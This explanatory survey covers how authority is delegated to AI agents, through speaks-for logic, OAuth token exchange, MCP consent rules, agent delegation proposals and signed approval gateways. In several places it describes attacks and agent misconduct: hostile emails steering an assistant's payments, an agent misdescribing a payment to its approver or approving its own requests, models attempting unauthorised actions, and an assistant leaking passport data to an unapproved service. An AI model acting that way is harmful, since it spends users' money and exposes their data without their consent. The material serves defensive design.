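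Lampson, Abadi and colleagues set out the classic theory of such chains in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). They point out that a person never communicates with a program directly. Statements reach the program over a *channel*, such as a keyboard, a network connection or an encryption key, and the program has to work out whose they are. Unlike BAN logic, the theory deals only with authority, not with secrecy or freshness.

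Principal $A$ *speaks for* principal $B$, written $A \Rightarrow B$, if anyone who hears $A$ say something may treat $B$ as having said it too:

$$(A \Rightarrow B) \supset \big((A \text{ says } s) \supset (B \text{ says } s)\big)$$

For example, the bank has a record that the key on Ana's phone speaks for Ana, so it treats an order signed with that key as hers. A principal can also let somebody else speak for it, just by saying so:

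$$\big(A \text{ says } (B \Rightarrow A)\big) \supset (B \Rightarrow A)$$

Lampson and colleagues justify this *handoff* by noting that $B$ could have asked $A$ to make each statement directly. That reasoning is weaker for an AI assistant, because a hostile email might get the assistant to make statements Ana would have refused to make.

If Ana gives the assistant all her authority, the bank will treat the €2,000 order as Ana's own. The assistant could also pass her authority to the travel company's agent, because anyone who speaks for Ana can let others speak for her. The bank would then accept the €900 charge as Ana's order, even though two programs stood between her and the payment.

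### Quoting and limited delegation

To keep the programs visible, the theory has an operator for quoting:

$$(A \mid B) \text{ says } s \;\equiv\; A \text{ says } (B \text{ says } s)$$

When $A$ quotes $B$, the quotation alone proves nothing about $B$, since $A$ may be mistaken or lying. The travel agent's message that Ana approved €900 is an example.

Delegation gives a quotation force by creating a compound principal, "$B$ for $A$". Ana states that the assistant, when it quotes her, speaks for "assistant for Ana". The assistant must accept by making the same statement, because both parties are responsible for what the compound principal says. The bank can then trace the plumber's €400 as follows:

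1. The bank's records show that Ana's key speaks for Ana and the assistant's key speaks for the assistant.
2. Ana's key has signed the delegation, and the assistant's key has signed the acceptance.
3. The assistant signs "Ana says: pay the plumber €400."
4. The bank concludes that "assistant for Ana" ordered the payment.
5. The bank looks up what "assistant for Ana" may do with the account, and finds, say, payments of up to €500 to saved payees.

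The bank can therefore allow the assistant less than it allows Ana. If the account's access list contains only Ana, the bank refuses the order, because "assistant for Ana" doesn't speak for Ana.

Quoting also lets a program indicate whose authority it is using, which Hardy's compiler couldn't do. If the assistant quotes Ben when it asks for €60 from Ana's account, the bank finds that Ben has no rights to the account. In the system Lampson and colleagues built, a program acting for several parties attaches a number to each call to identify which party it is acting for.

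But the bank can't check whether the quotation is accurate. If the email signed "Ana" convinces the assistant that she wants €2,000 sent, the assistant will quote her in good faith, the bank will reach step 4 as before, and only the limit in step 5 will stop the payment.

Delegations in this system also expire. Lampson and colleagues suggest a lifetime of about 30 minutes, after which $B$ must ask $A$ for a new one. When a user logs in to a workstation, the delegation also needs a countersignature from a temporary key. The workstation discards that key at logout, so anyone who later takes control of the workstation can't use it to renew the delegation.

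### One payment through token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, brings a similar distinction to the web. It lets a program exchange one token for another that suits its next task.

Suppose Ana has told her assistant to spend up to €500 on flights. The assistant already has a token from when she connected her account, and it now needs to call the bank's payment service. It asks the bank's authorization server for a new token:

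| Field in the request | Content in this case |
|---|---|
| `subject_token` | A token that identifies Ana, on whose behalf the assistant is asking |
| `actor_token` | A token that identifies the assistant |
| `audience` | The bank's payment service, where the assistant will use the new token |
| `scope` | Permission to make payments |

The server validates both tokens. Ana's token may contain a `may_act` entry that identifies who is allowed to act for her, and the server can check whether the assistant matches it. If the server approves the request, it can issue a short-lived token that identifies Ana as the subject, the assistant as the current actor and the payment service as the audience. The payment service can then check that the token is meant for it and covers payments, and that the assistant may make them for Ana.

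If the assistant leaves out its own token, the new token identifies only Ana. Jones and colleagues call this *impersonation*, because the payment service can't distinguish the assistant from Ana. Impersonation resembles a full handoff, although the token can be narrow in scope and expire quickly. A token that identifies both parties, as in "assistant for Ana", expresses *delegation*. The authorization server decides whether to issue a delegation token.

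If the travel company's agent will collect the money, it can make another token exchange. The new token can list the company's agent as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside as an earlier actor. But under this standard, the payment service must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the bank can't refuse a payment because it distrusts a program earlier in the chain.

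The nested entries record the original chain, though servers don't have to include them. Prakash's objection that token exchange leaves no record of this chain is therefore too strong. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap more precisely as the standard's lack of common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain across exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) similarly finds no consistent way to represent actors across the different types of token.

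The request also omits Ana's €500 limit. A scope is a list of words whose meaning each service defines, and the standard has no field for an amount, so the bank would have to define a scope for the limit or store it elsewhere. Every scope in a request also applies to every audience. If the assistant asks for permission to read and to pay at both the calendar and the bank, it is asking to do both things at both services. Using a separate token for each service avoids this.

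### Consent and token passthrough in the Model Context Protocol

An MCP server often connects an assistant to another company's service, such as a calendar provider. This kind of server, called a proxy, may log in to the provider with the same client identifier for every assistant. After Ana approves the proxy, the provider may leave a cookie in her browser and skip the approval page next time.

The security guidance for the Model Context Protocol explains how this can turn the proxy into a confused deputy. If the proxy lets new clients register themselves, an attacker can register one and get Ana to open a link that starts a login. The provider recognises the cookie and doesn't ask for her consent again, and the proxy sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker. Ana consented only for her own assistant, but the provider can't distinguish it from the attacker's client because the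 proxy uses the same identifier for every client.

The guidance therefore requires the proxy to obtain consent for each client itself:

- For each user, it must keep a record of the clients that the user has approved, and check it before sending the user to the provider.
- Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the tokens. Other sites must not be able to embed the page.
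- It must accept a return address only if it exactly matches the one the client registered.
- If it stores consent in a cookie, the cookie must apply to that client alone.
- It must wait until the user approves before setting the cookie that holds the login's random state value. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the consent page.

The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecates the automatic registration that this attack uses, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

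*Token passthrough* is a related fault, in which an MCP server accepts a token issued for a different service and forwards it unchanged. Suppose the assistant gives a proxy a token meant for Ana's bank. The proxy may be unable to tell which client is calling, and the bank's logs may show the request as coming from the wrong program. Anyone who steals such a token can reach the bank through the proxy. Under the guidance, MCP servers must not accept tokens that weren't issued for them. A server that needs to call another service can use token exchange instead. In an example by Jones and colleagues, a service trades the token it received for a new one that works only at the next service and lasts one minute.

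### Delegation designed for agents

In OAuth, the authorization server sets a token's limits when it issues the token. Several recent proposals are meant to let agents pass authority to one another more easily without expanding it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to existing systems. It argues that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The proposed credential extends OAuth and the widely used login standard OpenID Connect, and can also describe what the agent is unable to do. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do everything the doctor can. The agent can't process video, so it bases a diagnosis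 on the text alone. If its credential had included this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol puts the chain of authority in the token. A person or system signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that passes on authority adds a signed block with its own limits and the purpose of the delegation. If a block widens the permissions, the token fails verification. Ana could sign a €500 budget for her assistant, which could pass €300 of it to the travel agent without contacting the bank. After the work is done, an agent can add a block that records the result and the cost.

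In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) instead keep delegations in a graph that the authorization system consults on every request. They treat a delegation as a contract with conditions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read an employee's mail only while the agent is inside the company's network. The agent needs a valid delegation, and the organisation's existing rules must also allow the action. The framework adds its checks on top of these rules, so they don't have to be rewritten.

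| Proposal | Where the record of authority is | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | A credential that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect | Example use cases and a legal analysis |
| Prakash | Signed blocks that travel with the request | Working software, which rejected all 600 attempted attacks |
| Ibrahim and Li | A graph that the service checks at the time | Formal proofs, and speed tests on synthetic models |

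The choice between a travelling token and a central graph depends largely on how often conditions change. An agent can narrow Prakash's token without contacting its issuer, which is useful when the next agent belongs to another company. With a graph, a change takes effect at the next check, but every service needs access to the graph. Prakash compares eleven approaches on seven properties and finds that only his own has all seven. However, he chose the properties and tested his design against the attacks himself.

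Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, stress that neither proof of identity nor proof of delegation shows that a particular request is acceptable. They propose that the agent prove four things together: who it is, what it is asking for, the circumstances of the request, and that the request satisfies the current policy. A *zero-knowledge proof* could prove all four without revealing private details. Their prototype doesn't yet cover the circumstances, and they leave open how to ensure that the action the agent then takes is the one authorized.

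*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that permission for one step doesn't carry over to the next. For example, Ana might let her assistant read a bank statement but not send it to an outside service for analysis. The survey also distinguishes information used to make a decision from authority to act. The assistant can use a trusted address book to find out where to send a report, but it needs separate permission to send it.

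### When someone withdraws a permission

Suppose Ana lets her assistant make payments, and the assistant lets the travel agent do so. Ana may also have authorised the travel agent directly. Either way, both programs can make payments. But if Ana withdraws the assistant's permission, the travel agent should lose its permission only if it came solely through the assistant. A list of who can currently pay doesn't show where each permission came from.

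Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, calculate how much such a list can leave out. If one owner's authority passes among $N$ programs, at least

$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

different arrangements of grants can agree on who reaches whom today and still lead to different results after some later withdrawal. With two programs, as in Ana's case, there are at least two such arrangements. With ten, the system may need 45 yes-or-no facts beyond a complete record of who can reach whom.

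The researchers then tested whether language models could keep track of permissions. They wrote pairs of histories with identical permissions before a withdrawal but opposite correct answers after it. A model scored only if it got both histories right, so always answering "allow" would score zero. With the full history, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right. With a summary of at most 256 tokens, it got none right, but the two summaries in each pair were identical, so this result is weak evidence about its reasoning.

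In a harder test, models kept their own notes as events arrived. The notes were limited to 1,024 tokens, which was always enough for an exact record.

| Information available | Pairs right, Qwen3.6 | Pairs right, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record of grants | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |
| Full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| The model's own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

Correct notes didn't guarantee a correct answer. In the tests with expiring permissions, Gemma's notes contained enough information to pass mechanical checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The comparison between rows is imperfect because the prompts described the exact records as complete but warned that the notes might have gaps.

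When four open-weight models received the correct decision from a trusted source, they each got 15 or 16 of 16 pairs right. This shows only that they could use an answer they were given, but that may be all an agent needs. In another experiment, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 trials. All eight went through when the system only advised Qwen, but none did when a separate program checked each action against the true record. Qwen's judgement was equally poor in both sets, so the protection came entirely from the check.

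The record still has to exist somewhere, and token exchange doesn't maintain it automatically. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Ana cancels the assistant's original token, the travel agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the services pass on the cancellation. Short token lifetimes limit the damage without anyone tracing the whole chain.

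### What an approval has to cover

Many agent systems ask a person to approve important actions. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), this protects the person only if someone who has taken control of the agent cannot produce the approval, and if the approval applies to exactly the action that follows. European payment rules similarly require that the code a payer enters be valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw.

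Confirmation by chat meets neither condition. The assistant writes the question, so the description of the payment that Ana approves may be wrong. Other people, or the assistant itself, may also be able to write in the channel where she replies. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from the *Agents of Chaos* experiments in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the stranger who had requested the reset.

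Their own design, Agent Step-Up, places a gateway between the agent and the services it uses, on a separate computer that the agent can't control:

1. The gateway converts the agent's request into a standard description $\Delta$, which includes the tool, the recipients, any amounts and all other arguments.
2. It computes a short fingerprint of the description, $h = H(\Delta)$, using a hash function.
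3. It shows Ana a card on her phone, built from $\Delta$. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If Ana approves, a secret key on her phone signs a challenge computed from $h$, an identifier for this approval, a nonce, and the terms of any standing permission she chooses to give.
5. The gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the description it stored. If the agent has since sent different arguments, the gateway refuses to act.

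The card, the signature and the action therefore all depend on the same description. A one-time code isn't tied to that description, so a code that Ana types to approve €400 could be used to release €4,000.

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with the protocol analyser Tamarin, using 53 formal statements. All 53 gave the expected result, which for some was an attack on a deliberately weakened version of the design. For the full design, Tamarin proved that every directly approved action follows an approval of that same action, and that each approval permits at most one execution. It also proved that an outsider with Ana's public key can verify what her phone signed.

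The proof that she approved the action depends on three assumptions. When the researchers removed one, Tamarin found an attack:

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Ana decides from the card, not from the agent's explanation | The agent describes a payment of 5 to a friend, and Ana approves a payment of 500 to an attacker |
| Nobody but Ana can register the first key for her account | The agent registers a key and approves its own requests |
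| The page on her phone shows the card that matches the signature request | The page shows one payment and obtains a signature for another |

In the first case, the signature is still valid for the 500, so the bank could prove that Ana's phone approved the payment, even though Ana thought she was approving something else.

The experiments suggest that approvers catch far more attacks when they see the card. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. In one test, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied an attacker. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they saw the card. Across all attacks, the models caught 30% from the description and 98% from the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, but most of these refusals were due to placeholder text in the test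 messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%.

No people took part, so the results don't show how often Ana would notice a problem. In a simulation, an approver who always believed the agent's explanation let through 54% of attacks with or without the card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. Sending many requests also worked 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver, even with limits on the number of requests. A separate phone made no measurable difference, but the experiments never gave the attacker control of the computer's display, which is when a phone should help.

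Common tools for building agents offer less protection. By the researchers' reading, none of the ten they examined produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. They were able to test eight approval mechanisms to see whether each approval was tied to a particular action, and in four of them the action could change after the person had approved it. They also tested the Model Context Protocol's form for asking users questions. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. The protocol already directs sensitive questions to a different mode, which opens a web page.

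### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, records a user's authority in a signed *mandate*. An open mandate sets limits in advance, such as the payee, the currency or a total budget, and lets the agent make a purchase within them. Ana could sign one for flights costing up to €500, and the agent could then buy a ticket while she is asleep.

Kodathala and colleagues tried to get around these limits in version 0.2.0 of Google's reference software, which rejected every attempt to change what a mandate covered. The software stores each amount as a single number and identifies each payee by a fixed identifier, so a misleading name can't redirect the money. However, the sample approval screen shows only the name, which the merchant chooses, so two payees with different identifiers can look the same to Ana.

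It is harder to prevent someone from reusing a mandate. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2 enforces a total budget only if the company using it keeps a running total and supplies it with each check. Otherwise, Ana's €500 mandate could pay for two €300 bookings, because each is under the budget. They attribute this to the way a company integrates AP2, not to a flaw in the signed mandate. But that company may also be the merchant or payment service that Ana is relying on the mandate to restrain, so someone whom neither the agent nor the seller can influence needs to keep the running total.

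### Final standards and drafts

Much of this work is new, and few of the parts specific to agents are finished. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives dates for several of the recent efforts.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Approved as a Proposed Standard and published in 2020 |
| Web Authentication, the basis for signing with a key on a phone | W3C standard |
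| AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0, for asking a separate service whether to allow an action | Final specification, January 2026 |
| Model Context Protocol rules on consent and tokens | Part of the published protocol and its guidance |
| McGuinness's actor profile | Draft from April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Actor chains by Prasad and colleagues | Draft from June 2026, due to expire on 17 December 2026 |
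| Verifiable Intent, from Mastercard and Google | Open specification, released in early 2026 |
| FIDO Alliance standards for agents | In development since the spring of 2026 |
| Agent identity project at NIST, the US standards institute | Proposal from February 2026 |

Prakash reviewed four other drafts on agent identity that had appeared at the Internet Engineering Task Force by early 2026. One still had only a note to add security in place of text on authorization. A developer can use token exchange and audience checks today, but would have to choose a private convention to show a bank the whole chain from Ana to the travel agent.

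### Permitted but not wanted

Suppose Ana's assistant spends €480 on a nonrefundable flight that leaves at 5 a.m. The payment is within her limit, the token has the right audience, and every signature is valid, but she would never have chosen that flight.

Bhatia and Neuman argue that authorization systems conflate whether a payment follows the rules with whether it is what Ana wanted. Software can determine whether the payment follows the rules and confirm it afterwards, but what Ana wanted has no precise definition, so no check can settle it. Even her later feedback is unreliable evidence, since she may be judging how the trip turned out. They therefore object to the name "Verifiable Intent". The specification ties the amount, merchant and time to a signature and doesn't claim to enforce the user's open-ended instructions, but the name could suggest that it does.

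They propose that systems report the two answers separately, giving a yes or no on the rules and an openly uncertain estimate of whether the action matches the user's wishes. The system should require more confidence before taking actions it can't undo. They consider the objection that an estimate nobody can validate is hardly better than a false guarantee. They answer that the estimate at least shows the user the uncertainty. This is only partly convincing, because they concede that designers can't reliably calibrate the estimate. A figure of 90% might therefore mislead Ana about as much as the word "verified".

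Asking Ana to approve the exact flight is a more direct remedy, because she can see the departure time before the assistant pays. But this works only if the approval request shows the detail she cares about, and people who are asked often learn to approve without reading. Kodathala and colleagues also note that approval can't prevent actions the policy allows without it.

Refusing an action can also harm the user. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an assistant pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the tenant loses the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy, whereas the monitor gave the tenant no choice. They want systems to offer that choice before stopping,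 and they want permission tokens to include instructions for undoing an action where possible. They argue that leaving these instructions in the task's plan isn't enough, because another company's agent receives only the token.

They also warn that easy reversal might encourage developers to let agents guess more often, though nobody has measured this. To counter this, they propose recording each reversal against the agent that caused it, even if the user lost nothing.

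Zhou and Zhang point out that a good result doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its authority either. The assistant could find Ana the ideal flight by sending her passport details to a service she never approved. She would be pleased with the booking and might never learn how the assistant got it.
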